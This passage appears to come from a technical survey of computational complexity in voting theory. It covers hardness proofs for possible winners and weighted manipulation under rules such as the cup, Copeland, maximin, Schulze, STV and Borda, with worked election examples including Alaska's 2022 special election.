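|---|---|---|
| bac | yes | no |
| acb | no | yes |
| abc | no | no |

No completion has "yes" twice, because such a ballot would rank c above b and b above a, and therefore c above a by transitivity. So no ballot helps both b against a and c against b. The ballots that help b and the ballots that help c must each weigh at least 6. Together they weigh 12, so each group weighs exactly 6, and halving the weights gives an even split of the original numbers.

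With {1, 2, 3}, the voter of weight 6 can vote acb and the other two bac. Then b beats a by 1 and c beats b by 1, so c wins the cup. With {1, 1, 4}, if the voter of weight 8 votes bac, the other voters can add at most 4 for c against b, so b beats both a and c. If the voter of weight 8 votes acb or abc, the others can add at most 4 for b against a, so a wins the first contest by at least 3 and the second by 1.

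For general K, c leads a by 4K − 1 on the complete ballots, and the partial ballots add 4K for a against c. The other two leads are still 1, and each needs support from partial ballots with a total weight of at least 2K. So c is a possible winner exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

The result holds for every larger number of candidates and for every shape of agenda in which each candidate appears once. All voters rank the additional candidates at the bottom, so these lose to a, b and c. One half of the draw has at least two places, so a and b can start on opposite sides of that half and c in the other half. Then a and b meet in the semifinal, and the winner meets c in the final. This includes balanced agendas, in which the number of contests a candidate must win to take the cup differs by at most one between candidates. Checking whether a candidate must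 win the cup is still easy with three candidates but hard with four.

Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, uses the same ballots to describe a campaigning problem. An advertising campaign may change voters' minds about one pair of candidates, and a briber may be able to change the lower places on a ballot but not the top one. Walsh concluded that changing only some of a voter's preferences can be harder to plan than changing the whole ballot.

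The proof requires ballots to be transitive. Lang and colleagues point out that some voters hold cyclic preferences. If ballots could contain cycles, each open pair could be decided separately, and all twelve units of weight could go to b against a and to c against b. The algorithm for manipulation would then work for partial ballots too.

### A majority cycle with margins of one

When c wins this cup, b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, each by exactly 1. This majority cycle can be used to prove more than the hardness of the cup.

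For the Schwartz set, Lang and colleagues asked whether some completion makes the chosen candidate win when the chair can choose the agenda after seeing the completed ballots. Their election is the one above with the names of b and c exchanged. With the original names, a beats c in every completion, so the only agenda that can help c makes a meet b first and lets c meet the winner. The cup reduction already uses this agenda, so letting the chair choose another doesn't help c. Deciding whether c can be in the Schwartz set is therefore NP-complete with three candidates.

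The result also holds when the agenda must be balanced. With three candidates, every agenda in which each candidate appears once is balanced. With more candidates, the additional ones again lose to a, b and c, and the chair can place them anywhere as long as a and b meet before either meets c.

Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2008), in *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda*, had already published this result and connected it with the decision to stay in a race, since a candidate who cannot find out whether they still have a chance is less likely to drop out. However, the problem is easy if the goal is to be the only member of the Schwartz set and the total weight is odd. There are then no ties, so a candidate is alone in the set exactly when they are the Condorcet winner.

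A proof about blank ballots uses a similar cycle. Conitzer and colleagues studied a cup in which the organisers draw the agenda at random after the vote, and asked whether manipulators can raise p's chance of winning above a given level. This is easy with up to six candidates and NP-complete with seven. In the proof, the complete ballots give p's rival b a lead of 4K − 1 over another rival, a, and two other margins are 1. To maximise p's chance, the manipulators must keep the two small margins and reverse b's lead, which requires all of them to rank a above b. The usual division into halves follows. With partial ballots, the order of one pair is fixed from the start, and three candidates are enough.

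### Copeland, maximin and Schulze with three candidates

The same ballots settle a whole class of rules. Consider any rule that always elects somebody and meets three conditions:

- It uses only the pairwise margins.
- It treats all candidates alike.
- It elects only the Condorcet winner when there is one.

Under every such rule, c is a possible co-winner of the election above exactly when the numbers split evenly.

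Suppose first that the numbers don't split. We know that a beats c in every completion, and that c cannot beat b while b beats a. The total weight, 8K − 1, is odd, so no contest ends in a tie. If a beats b, a is the Condorcet winner. If b beats a, then c does not beat b, so b beats both rivals and is the Condorcet winner. So c loses in both cases.

Now suppose that they do split. Completing the ballots accordingly produces the cycle with three margins of 1. Renaming b as a, a as c and c as b leaves every margin the same, so a rule that uses only margins and treats candidates alike elects all three, including c.

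For K = 3, the total weight is 23. Under Copeland, all three candidates have one point. Under maximin, each candidate has support of weight 11 in their worst contest. Under Schulze's rule, every strongest path has strength 1. Finding possible co-winners is therefore NP-complete with three candidates under all three rules. The problem remains NP-complete with more candidates if every voter ranks the additional ones last.

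The cycle leaves c sharing first place, but a small change to the weights makes c win alone under maximin and Schulze's rule. The first complete ballot now has weight 3 instead of 1, and the other two each have weight 2K − 2 instead of 2K − 1. On the complete ballots, c still leads a by 4K − 1, but the other two leads are now 3. An even split is still necessary, because any less support would turn a lead of 3 into a deficit of at least 1. After an even split, c loses to a by 1, a loses to b by 3, and b loses to c by 3. For K = 3, the lowest support in any pairwise contest is 11 for c and 10 for each rival, so c is the only maximin winner. Under Schulze's rule, c's strongest path to each rival has strength 3, and each rival's strongest path to c has strength 1.

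The changed election also works for ranked pairs, a rule that confirms victories in order from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here the rule confirms c over b and b over a, skips a over c, and elects c.

### Why manipulation suggested a higher number

For Copeland and maximin, Walsh had used results on manipulation to show that the possible winner problem is hard with four candidates. The cycle lowers this number to three, the smallest possible, because the problem is always easy with two.

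Manipulation under maximin is easy with three candidates because the manipulators can again vote as a bloc. To show this, Conitzer and colleagues start from any successful set of ballots with p first. If a and b each did worse against the other than against p, one of them would have at least half of the total weight in the contest between them and even more against p. Then p would have less than half against that rival and could not win. So at least one rival, say a, does at least as badly against p as against b. All the manipulators can then switch to pab. This changes neither p's score nor a's, and b's score can only fall.

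A fourth candidate removes this possibility. For K = 3, their maximin election has complete ballots abcp (weight 20), bcap (weight 20), cabp (weight 11) and pcab (weight 15), and blank ballots of weight 2ki. If all the manipulators put p first, p has 15 + 12 = 27 in each contest. The rivals' worst contests on the complete ballots are:

- a against c, with 20,
- b against a, with 20,
- c against b, with 26.

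If p is to win, no blank ballot can rank c above b, because even the lightest one would bring c's score to at least 28. A ballot that ranked c above a and a above b would also rank c above b, so every blank ballot must rank a above c or b above a. Each ballot therefore adds its weight to a's worst contest, b's worst contest, or both. To stay below p, a and b can each gain at most 6. The blank ballots weigh 12 in total, so p wins only if they can be split into two groups of weight 6.

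Both proofs use transitivity: in the partial election it prevents a ballot from giving c both kinds of help, while in the four-candidate election it forces a ballot to help at least one of p's rivals.

Weighted manipulation is computationally easy under Schulze's rule. Gaspers and colleagues proved that if weighted manipulators can make p a co-winner, they can do so by all casting the same ballot. When the number of candidates is fixed, it is therefore enough to try each possible ranking once. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (Müller and Kosub, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any number of candidates, for both co-winners and sole winners.

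For each rival x, their algorithm keeps an upper limit on the strength of the paths from x back to p. The limits start very high, and two rules lower them:

- To win alone, p must reach x by a stronger path than x has to p. The limit for x therefore can't exceed the strongest path from p to x that is possible with the manipulators' full support, taking into account the limits for the candidates along the way.
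- If y's margin over x will be at least as large as y's limit even when all the manipulators oppose y, then x's limit can't be higher than y's. Otherwise y could reach p through x by too strong a path.

When neither rule applies any more, the algorithm compares each rival's limit with that rival's direct margin over p when all the manipulators put p first. If every limit is larger than the margin, p can win alone, and the limits can be used to build one ballot for the whole group. An earlier algorithm by Gaspers and colleagues lowered some limits by only 2 at a time, which takes far too long when weights have many digits. Müller and Kosub lower them directly to one of a small number of values, so the number of steps does not grow with the weights.

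*Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) also proves that identical ballots are enough under ranked pairs with up to four candidates.

| Rule | Weighted manipulation | Possible winners with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | easy for any number of candidates | NP-complete from three |
| Schulze | easy for any number of candidates | NP-complete from three |
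| Ranked pairs | easy with up to four | NP-complete from three |
| Maximin | NP-complete from four | NP-complete from three |

In each row, manipulators can still vote as a bloc when there are three candidates. In the cycle election, the partial ballots can't all be completed the same way if c is to win. They all rank a above c, but half of their weight must go to bac and the other half to acb.

### Ties under Copeland

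Copeland is missing from this table because its results depend on ties. With three candidates and an odd total weight, finding a possible sole winner is easy. No pairwise contest can end in a tie, so either a Condorcet winner wins alone or there is a cycle and all three candidates have one point. A possible sole winner is therefore a possible Condorcet winner, and checking one completion of the ballots is enough to test for that. Finding a possible co-winner in the same elections is NP-complete.

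The sole-winner problem becomes hard once the total weight may be even. If the first complete ballot in the cup election has weight 2 instead of 1, c ties with a in every completion. After an even split, c beats b by 2 and b beats a by 2. If a tie is worth t > 0 points, c has 1 + t points, b has 1 and a has t, so c wins alone. Without an even split, c cannot win alone, because either a beats b and gets 1 + t points, the most c can get, or b beats both rivals.

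Walsh's 2008 paper uses ties differently to prove that Copeland is hard with partial ballots even when there are only three candidates. Two complete ballots, each of weight K, rank the candidates cab and cba. For each ki, a voter of weight ki ranks c last and leaves the order of a and b open. The candidate c then ties with both rivals in every completion. If a and b also tie, all three candidates share first place. Otherwise, the winner between a and b has one and a half points and c has one.

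This election can't be used to prove anything about maximin or Schulze's rule. If a beats b, neither a nor c loses to anyone, so c shares first place under both rules whether or not the numbers split. The cycle with an odd total avoids this problem.

Whole-ballot manipulation of Copeland is already NP-complete with three candidates if a tie for first place counts as a success for the manipulators. Walsh described this manipulation as easy, but his comparison combines results that treat ties differently. The easy result, from Conitzer and colleagues, counts a tie for first place as a failure, while the election just described needs it to count as a success. To show that manipulation is hard in that case, we reverse all of that election's ballots and leave the open ones blank. The complete ballots then put c last, and the manipulators must put c first for it to tie with both rivals. They also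 need a and b to tie, which again requires an even split.

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008), in *Copeland Voting*, worked out the effect of ties for weighted manipulation with three candidates:

| Goal | Tie worth 0 | Tie worth between 0 and 1 | Tie worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-winner | NP-complete | NP-complete | easy |
| Sole winner | NP-complete | easy | easy |

One of their elections shows how the value of a tie can change the second row. Two complete ballots of weight K each read apb and bap, and the manipulators, with a total weight of 2K, put p first. Then p beats b and ties with a. If a tie is worth nothing, p has one point, and the winner between a and b also has one. For p to win alone, a and b must tie, so the manipulators have to split their weight evenly between pab and pba. If a tie is worth half a point, p has one and a half points. The manipulators can then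 all vote pba, whatever their individual weights, and p wins alone because b finishes with one point and a with half a point.

With partial ballots, all six cases are NP-complete. The cycle election proves this for the first row, whatever ties are worth, because it contains no ties. For the second row, the election with the weight raised to 2 proves it when ties are worth something, and the manipulation result proves it when they are worth nothing.

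Conitzer and colleagues' four-candidate proof for Copeland also depends on a tie. For K = 3, its complete ballots are pabc and cpba, with weight 8 each, and abcp and bacp, with weight 4 each. Every contest except a against b has a margin of 8, so the manipulators, whose total weight is 6, can change only the result between a and b. In the other contests, p beats a and b but loses to c, and a and b both beat c. Whoever wins between a and b therefore has the same score as p, and p wins alone only if they tie. If sharing first place were enough, p would succeed however the manipulators voted.

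Copeland's rule is known as Llull's rule when a tie is worth a full point. According to *X THEN X* (2013), weighted manipulation of Llull's rule with four candidates can be solved in polynomial time, though the proof is complicated. Adding a runoff under the same rule makes the manipulation problem NP-complete.

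## Elimination rules: single transferable vote and plurality with runoff

Under scoring rules and the main pairwise rules, moving a candidate up a ballot never makes that candidate lose. Elimination rules lack this property because they remove candidates in rounds, so whether a candidate wins can depend on which rival is eliminated first.

Under single transferable vote (STV), each ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. The candidate with the lowest total is eliminated, and the count repeats until one candidate is left. In the United States, STV with a single winner is usually called ranked-choice voting. Plurality with runoff has only two rounds. The two candidates with the most first places advance to the second, where each ballot counts for whichever of them it ranks higher. Many countries elect presidents this way but have voters return for the second round, whereas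 here both rounds use the same ranked ballots.

With three candidates, keeping the best two is the same as dropping the worst, so the two rules always agree. With four they can differ. Suppose the ballots are abcd (weight 7), bcad (weight 6), cbad (weight 5) and dcba (weight 3). Under plurality with runoff, a and b advance, and b wins by 14 to 7. Under STV, d drops out first and c rises to 8. That leaves b last with 6, so b drops out next, and c beats a by 14 to 7.

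### Following the two rounds

Walsh proved in 2007 that both rules are hard with three candidates, using an election that consists of:

- a complete ballot of weight 6K − 1 that ranks b over c over a,
- a complete ballot of weight 4K that ranks a over b over c,
- a complete ballot of weight 4K that ranks c over b over a,
- a blank ballot of weight 2ki for each number ki.

For K = 3, the complete ballots have weights 17, 12 and 12. The blank ballots weigh 2, 4 and 6 for {1, 2, 3}, and 2, 2 and 8 for {1, 1, 4}. The blank ballots total 12 in both cases, so all the ballots together weigh 53.

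The table shows four ways to fill in the blank ballots for {1, 2, 3}.

| First places on the blank ballots | First round (a, b, c) | Drops out | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for a, 6 for c | 18, 17, 18 | b | c beats a by 35 to 18 |
| 12 for a | 24, 17, 12 | c | b beats a by 29 to 24 |
| 12 for c | 12, 17, 24 | a | b beats c by 29 to 24 |
| 12 for b | 12, 29, 12 | a or c | b wins by 41 to 12 |

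In the first row, b is eliminated by a single vote. The ballot of weight 17 then passes to its second choice, c, who wins easily. In the other rows, b survives the first round and receives the complete ballot of whichever rival is eliminated. That gives b at least 17 + 12 = 29 votes, more than half of 53.

With {1, 1, 4}, b is never last in the first round and so wins the election however the voters fill in the blanks. If the ballot of weight 8 ranks candidate a first, the other two ballots can bring c to at most 12 + 4 = 16, which is less than b's 17. If it ranks c first, a can reach at most 16. If it ranks b first, neither a nor c can exceed 16.

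The general proof has the same two steps. For b to drop out, both rivals need at least 6K − 1 votes, so each needs at least 2K − 1 from the blank ballots. Because the blank weights are even, each rival actually needs at least 2K. This uses all 4K of the blank weight, so the numbers must split into two groups with equal sums. If b survives, it finishes with at least 10K − 1 of the 18K − 1 votes, which is a majority.

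### Two results from one election

The candidate c wins in exactly those completions that split the blank weight evenly between a and c, and b wins in all the others. Two conclusions follow:

- c is a possible winner exactly when the numbers can be split.
- b is a necessary winner exactly when they cannot.

With three candidates and weighted voters, finding possible winners is therefore NP-complete under both rules, and finding necessary winners is coNP-complete. The election also shows that it can be hard to know when to stop asking voters for their preferences. Since b can always win and a never can, the result is certain exactly when there is no even split.

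In the proof printed in 2007, Walsh follows the count correctly until c is elected, but then mistakenly writes that b can win if the numbers split. The 2008 version has c instead.

Ties do not affect whether b wins, so the same election covers both co-winners and sole winners. In the first round, b's total is always odd and its rivals' totals are always even, so b cannot tie with either rival. The rivals can tie with each other for last place, but b wins whichever of them is eliminated. The final cannot end in a tie because the total weight is odd.

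The weighted manipulation problem is hard too, because the incomplete ballots are entirely blank. The first two conclusions still hold if the voters with incomplete ballots have all put b last and left open only the order of a and c, since an even split only requires a choice between a and c for first place. As with the earlier rules, additional candidates can go at the bottom of every ballot.

Walsh adapted the election from an earlier one by Conitzer and colleagues, which has the same weights but cab in place of cba. The earlier election is enough to prove that deciding whether c can win is hard, but it cannot be used for necessary winners. For example, suppose the numbers are {1, 1, 4}, the heaviest blank ballot puts a first, and the other two put c first. The totals are then 20 for a, 17 for b and 16 for c, so c drops out. The complete ballot cab passes to a, who wins with at least 32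 votes. So b is not a necessary winner, even though the numbers cannot be split into two sets with equal sums.

Conitzer and colleagues used a second election to show that it is hard to stop a candidate h from winning. Its complete ballots are ahb and bha, with weight 6K each, and hab, with weight 8K − 1. These are Walsh's three ballots with the candidates renamed and 2K added to each weight. After an even split, h has 8K − 1 votes and each rival has 8K, so h drops out and a wins the final. Conitzer and colleagues could therefore have used this election to prove both results as well.

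### Candidates on a line

Voters' preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. The line might run from the political left to the right, or from low to high tax rates. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009), in *The Shield that Never Was*, state the condition for any three candidates on the line. A voter who prefers one outer candidate to the middle one must also prefer the middle one to the other outer candidate.

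If the order on the line is a, b, c, this means that nobody ranks b last, which leaves four of the six rankings: abc, bac, bca and cba. All three complete ballots in Walsh's election are among these four. Walsh had to change the older election because it contains cab, which ranks b last.

The hardness proof still works if the blank ballots must be single-peaked as well. If the numbers can be split evenly, the voters in one group can vote abc and those in the other cba. If they can't, b wins in every completion, including every single-peaked one. The restriction rules out two of the six rankings of a, b and c, but a voter can still put any of the three first, which is all the proof requires. Any additional candidates can be placed to the right of c on the axis and ranked last, in left-to-right order, on every ballot.

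This is surprising because single-peaked preferences usually make it easy to find a winner. If the total weight is odd, they guarantee a Condorcet winner. In this election the Condorcet winner is b in every completion, single-peaked or not. For K = 3, the complete ballots alone give b 29 votes against either rival, who can reach at most 24. Under the cup, Copeland, maximin or Schulze's rule, b therefore wins however the blank ballots are filled in. Under STV, b may still drop out first because it has too few first-place votes, which election analysts call a centre squeeze.

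Faliszewski and colleagues showed that many other manipulation problems become easy when preferences are single-peaked. They credit Walsh's result on STV with inspiring them to look for problems that stay hard.

### Helping a rival in order to win

Under STV, unlike Borda or veto, putting the favourite first on a blank ballot can be the wrong choice.

In the {1, 2, 3} example, how the voter of weight 6 must vote for c to win depends on the ballots of the voters of weights 2 and 4. If both put a first, the totals so far are 18 for a, 17 for b and 12 for c, and the voter of weight 6 must put c first to keep c in the race. If both put c first, a has only 12 votes, and the voter of weight 6 must put a first. Putting c first instead would raise c to 24, but a would be eliminated and b would then beat c by 29 to 24.

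The second case is an example of monotonicity failure. Miller (2012), in *Closeness Matters*, defines this for STV to mean that winning more first places can make a candidate lose and winning fewer can make a candidate win. Here c wins with 18 first places but loses with 24, because the extra six come from a, the rival that c can beat in the final.

*The Australian Vote* (2025) describes monotonicity failure as an exchange of votes between two candidates who, like a and c here, are not Condorcet winners. It argues that such failures should be rare because few elections are real contests between three candidates. The elections in the hardness proof are such contests, since an even split leaves the first-round totals within one vote of each other. If three-way contests are rare, finding possible winners may be easier in most real elections than in this worst case.

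Monotonicity failure also explains why a simple method for blocking a candidate doesn't work under STV. Conitzer and colleagues considered rules that give every candidate a score and never lower it when the candidate moves up a ballot. To stop a candidate h from winning under such a rule, the manipulators can try each rival in turn, all ranking that rival first and h last. If h can be stopped at all, one of these attempts succeeds.

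In Walsh's election with {1, 2, 3}, the manipulators want to stop b from winning. If they all vote acb, c drops out and b beats a by 29 to 24. If they all vote cab, a drops out and b beats c by the same score. But they can stop b by splitting their total weight evenly between the two votes.

This problem seems to be typical of elimination rules. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh list the complexity of manipulating 15 voting rules. With weighted voters and three candidates, blocking a candidate is NP-complete for only three of them: STV, plurality with runoff, and Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score. They also note that rules with several rounds of elimination tend to be harder to manipulate than single-stage rules.

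### A squeezed candidate in Alaska

Alaska first used ranked-choice voting in the August 2022 special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives. The three main candidates were Nick Begich, Sarah Palin and Mary Peltola. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) gives the first-place totals as 53,810 for Begich, 58,973 for Palin and 75,799 for Peltola. Begich had the fewest and was eliminated, and 27,053 of his ballots went to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola. Peltola won the final round by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

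Begich was in the same position as b. According to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026), the ballots show that a majority of voters preferred him to Palin and a majority preferred him to Peltola.

The remaining 11,290 Begich ballots went to neither finalist. If we treat them as partial ballots that leave the order of Palin and Peltola open, Palin is also a possible winner, since she would have won with at least 8,266 of them. All the ballots have equal weight, so it doesn't matter which voters those are, and we can check this with a single subtraction instead of searching for an even split.

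Palin was a possible winner, but not necessarily a likely one. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) fills in ballots that name only one candidate in the same proportions as the ballots of other voters with the same first choice. Applied to Alaska, this method gives Palin about 7,180 of the open ballots and Peltola about 4,110, and Peltola still wins by more than 2,100 votes.

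## The same question without weights

All the hardness proofs so far use voters with different weights. When every voter has weight 1, finding possible winners is easy under every rule in the previous sections if the number of candidates is fixed. If that number can grow, the problem stays easy for plurality and veto but is NP-complete for Borda and most other common rules.

### A fixed number of candidates

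If two voters with equal weights swap ballots, no candidate's total changes, so when all weights are equal, the result depends only on how many voters cast each ranking. For example, two blank ballots over three candidates have 36 completions but only 21 distinct tallies of rankings. In 6 of these tallies both voters cast the same ranking, and in the other 15 they cast different ones.

With 100 blank ballots, the number of completions is 6¹⁰⁰, which has 78 digits. An outcome consists of six whole numbers, one for each ranking, that add up to 100. Each outcome corresponds to a row of 105 places in which 100 places stand for voters and five hold dividers that separate the voters into six groups. There are (105 × 104 × 103 × 102 × 101) / 120 = 96,560,646 ways to place the dividers, and a computer can check who wins in each of these outcomes. Doubling the number of voters squares the number of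 completions but multiplies the number of outcomes by only about 30.

In general, m candidates have m! rankings, and n voters can produce at most (n + 1)^(m! − 1) outcomes. The number of voters choosing each of the first m! − 1 rankings lies between 0 and n, and these counts determine the last one. If m is fixed, the bound is polynomial in n.

The same method works for partial ballots if we group voters who have fixed the same pairs. There are only 19 possible ballots over three candidates: one blank, six that fix one pair, six that fix two pairs and six that are complete. Suppose 60 voters have fixed only a over c, and 40 have fixed only b over a. Each of these ballots has three completions, so the first group has 1,891 distinct outcomes and the second has 861, which makes 1,891 × 861 = 1,628,151 combinations. There are never more than 19 groups, so the product remains polynomial in the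 number of voters.

Walsh used this argument to show that possible and necessary winners are easy to find when weights are equal and the number of candidates is bounded. Pini and colleagues wrote that there are only polynomially many ways to complete the ballots in this case. That is true only if completions count as the same when they differ only in which voter cast which ballot.

A polynomial bound doesn't make the method practical. The exponent is 5 for three candidates, 23 for four and 119 for five. With four candidates, 100 blank ballots have about 5 × 10²⁴ outcomes.

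The argument fails when voters have different weights. If voters of weights 3 and 5 swap ballots, the totals can change. With 100 different weights, every group contains a single voter, and there are again 6¹⁰⁰ completions.

### The classification of scoring rules

Listing outcomes is also impractical when there are many candidates, because a single blank ballot over 20 candidates can be completed in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. In that case, whether a faster method exists depends on the voting rule.

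A scoring rule for any number of candidates has one list of scores for each number of candidates. The rule is "pure" if each list comes from the previous one by inserting one more score, with the scores still in descending order. Borda is pure because inserting a 3 turns (2, 1, 0) into (3, 2, 1, 0). The inserted score is always 0 for plurality and always 1 for veto. A rule that used plurality for three candidates and Borda for four would not be pure, since no single insertion turns (1, 0, 0) into (3, 2, 1, 0).

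In *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections* (2010), Betzler and Dorn studied pure scoring rules with equal weights and any number of candidates. They proved that finding possible winners is easy for plurality and veto and NP-complete for all other such rules except one, which they left open. That rule, (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), gives two points for first place, none for last place and one for every place in between. Baumeister and Rothe then proved that the problem is NP-complete for this rule too, even though its scores are the sum of the plurality scores (1, 0, ..., 0) and the veto scores (1, ..., 1, 0).

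### Why plurality and veto stay easy

Under plurality, each ballot gives one point to the candidate ranked first. We put p at the top of every ballot on which the voter has ranked nobody above p, which gives p the highest possible total, s. The point from each remaining ballot must go to a rival whom the voter has not placed below anyone. p can win if and only if these points can be distributed so that no rival gets more than s, or more than s − 1 if p has to win alone.

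Betzler and Dorn illustrate this with five voters and four candidates. The question is whether c can win alone.

| Ballot | What the voter has fixed | Who can come first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a over c over d, and b over c | a or b |
| 2 | c over a over b | c or d |
| 3 | a over d over b | a or c |
| 4 | a over b over c | a or d |
| 5 | a over c, and b over d | a or b |

Candidate c can come first on ballots 2 and 3 and so gets two points. For c to win, each rival can have at most one. This works if ballot 4 goes to d, ballot 1 to a and ballot 5 to b. If we start by giving ballot 4 to a instead, c can't win, because ballots 1 and 5 can go only to a or b, and one of them would end up with at least two points.

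With many ballots, a computer can find such an assignment by solving a network flow problem. The network has one node for each remaining ballot and one for each rival, and points flow through it from a source to a sink:

- from the source to each ballot, with room for one point,
- from each ballot to every rival who can come first on it, again with room for one point,
- from each rival to the sink, with room for as many points as that rival may have.

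Candidate p can win exactly when the network can carry one point from every remaining ballot at once. Standard algorithms find the largest flow in polynomial time. Because all the capacities are whole numbers, these algorithms find a flow that uses only whole numbers, so each ballot's point goes to a single rival.

For veto, the algorithm keeps p out of last place wherever possible and works out how many last places each rival needs so as not to beat p. The flow now runs from the rivals to the ballots. Each rival's outgoing flow is the number of vetoes they need, and each ballot can take one. If every needed veto can be assigned to a ballot, p can win.

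With weights, the plurality network can give the wrong answer. In the earlier plurality election, p has 3 points and voters of weights 1, 1 and 4 must each put a or b first. For p to tie for first place, neither rival may get more than 3 points. The network can stay within this limit by sending a one point from each voter, and sending b the remaining three points from the voter of weight 4. This flow uses only whole numbers, but it splits a voter. In the election, the voter of weight 4 must give all four points to one rival, who then beats p.

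### Moving one candidate moves others

For most scoring rules, several places on each ballot matter, and the candidates a voter has already compared can't be placed independently. *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences* (Kenig, 2018) gives an example with the rule (3, 1, 1, 0). Two voters rank abcd, two rank bacd, and a fifth has said only that b ranks above a. After the first four ballots, a and b have 8 points each. If the fifth voter ranks a as high as possible, b must come first and a second, so b wins by 11 to 9. But a does better in third place, because the ballot cbad leaves a and b tied for first with 9 points each.

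Xia and Conitzer used the same effect to prove that Borda is hard. They reduced from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete puzzle. An instance consists of a set of elements and a list of subsets with three elements each. The question is whether we can choose some of the subsets so that every element is in exactly one of them. Here are two instances with the elements 1 to 6:

- {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5} have an exact cover, which consists of the first two subsets.
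- {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6} have none, because a cover needs two subsets with no element in common, and any two of these share one.

The election has a candidate for each element, the chosen candidate p, a strong rival w and a weak candidate d. There is one incomplete ballot for each subset. For the first instance, the ballots look like this when w is at the top:

| Subset | Ballot with w at the top |
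|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | w, 1, 2, 3, d, p, 4, 5, 6 |
| {4, 5, 6} | w, 4, 5, 6, d, p, 1, 2, 3 |
| {1, 4, 5} | w, 1, 4, 5, d, p, 2, 3, 6 |

The voters have fixed everything except how w compares with the next four candidates, so w can be in any of the first five places. Each time w moves down one place, w loses a Borda point and the candidate who moves up gains one. To drop below d, w must first drop below all three element candidates on that ballot.

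We can add complete ballots so that, with w at the top of all three incomplete ballots, the totals are 341 for p, 349 for w, 340 for each element candidate and 294 for d. For p to share first place, w must then lose at least 8 points, and no element candidate may gain more than one.

In the first instance, w can move below d on the ballots for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. w then loses 4 points on each ballot, and each element candidate moves up exactly once. Now p, w and all six element candidates have 341 points, so p is a co-winner.

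In the second instance, w can drop below each element candidate on at most one ballot, because a second drop would give that candidate 342 points and it would beat p. This means w loses at most 6 points to the element candidates. Since any two subsets share an element, w can drop below d on only one ballot, where it loses one more point. So w still has at least 342 points, and p cannot win.

The general proof uses the same count. With q elements, w starts 4q/3 points ahead of p, and each element candidate starts one point behind p. Suppose that p wins in some completion and that w is below d on j ballots. On these ballots w has dropped below 3j element candidates, all different, so j is at most q/3. Overall, w has lost at most q points to element candidates and j points to d, which adds up to the required 4q/3 only if j = q/3. The j subsets then contain q different elements and so form an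 exact cover. Conversely, given an exact cover, moving w below d on the corresponding ballots makes p a co-winner.

If p has to win alone, each element candidate starts two points behind p instead of one, and w's initial lead is one point smaller.

### Building complete ballots with chosen scores

The proof assumes that complete ballots can produce the necessary totals. With weights, one heavy ballot can create a large lead, but here every ballot counts once. Betzler and Dorn describe a general method that uses blocks of ballots. A block consists of any ranking of the candidates and all its rotations, which are made by repeatedly moving the first candidate to the end. Every candidate appears once in each place, so a block gives everybody the same score. With nine candidates under Borda, that score is 0 + 1 + ... + 8 = 36 points.

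To raise one candidate's score, we choose a ballot in the block on which d is above that candidate and swap the two. If they are five places apart, the candidate gains 5 points and d loses 5, and the other scores stay the same. The method needs a candidate like d who has no chance of winning and can lose all these points.

The first instance above needs nine blocks, or 81 complete ballots:

| Candidate | Incomplete ballots, w at the top | Nine blocks | Swaps with d | Total |
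|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 9 | 324 | +8 | 341 |
| w | 24 | 324 | +1 | 349 |
| 1 | 16 | 324 | 0 | 340 |
| 2 | 9 | 324 | +7 | 340 |
| 3 | 6 | 324 | +10 | 340 |
| 4 | 15 | 324 | +1 | 340 |
| 5 | 12 | 324 | +4 | 340 |
| 6 | 5 | 324 | +11 | 340 |
| d | 12 | 324 | −42 | 294 |

A swap can raise a score by at most 8 points, so candidates 3 and 6 need two blocks each. The second instance needs different swaps but can have the same totals, again with nine blocks. In general, the number of complete ballots is polynomial in the size of the puzzle because the score differences are small.

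### Many candidates or long numbers

The Borda proof with weights needs only three candidates, because the digits of the weights encode the whole PARTITION instance. In the proof without weights, each element of the exact cover puzzle has its own candidate, and the incomplete ballots show which elements belong together. The numbers there stay small, with w starting only 400 points ahead of p even when there are 300 elements.

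Neither construction can replace the other. Splitting heavy voters into voters of weight 1 would take too many ballots. The exact cover construction needs a new candidate for every element, so it doesn't apply to elections with three candidates.

### Other scoring rules

Xia and Conitzer's proof depends on Borda's equal point gaps between adjacent places. An element candidate can appear in different places on different ballots, but it always gains one point by moving up one place. If the gaps differ, the gain depends on the place. Betzler and Dorn solve this by using three ballots for each subset and rotating its elements, for example 1, 2, 3 on the first ballot, 2, 3, 1 on the second and 3, 1, 2 on the third. If w moves down on all three, each element candidate gains the same total. Additional candidates ensure that w moves down on all three ballots or on none.

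Rules such as 2-approval need another approach because most places earn the same score. For these, Xia and Conitzer reduced from 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause on a list is satisfied. A clause names three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds.

The election has a candidate for each of the two values of each variable, and further candidates who serve as copies of them. For p to win, each of these candidates can get at most one point from the incomplete ballots. For each variable, one ballot puts p first and leaves open which of the two values comes second. We reject the value placed second, which gets a point. It can't take another on the next ballot, so two of its copies must take the points there. A chain of such ballots gives every copy of the rejected value its one point. Each clause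 also has a ballot on which a copy representing one of its three conditions must get a point, and only copies of values we have kept can still take it. So p can win exactly when some choice of values satisfies all the clauses.

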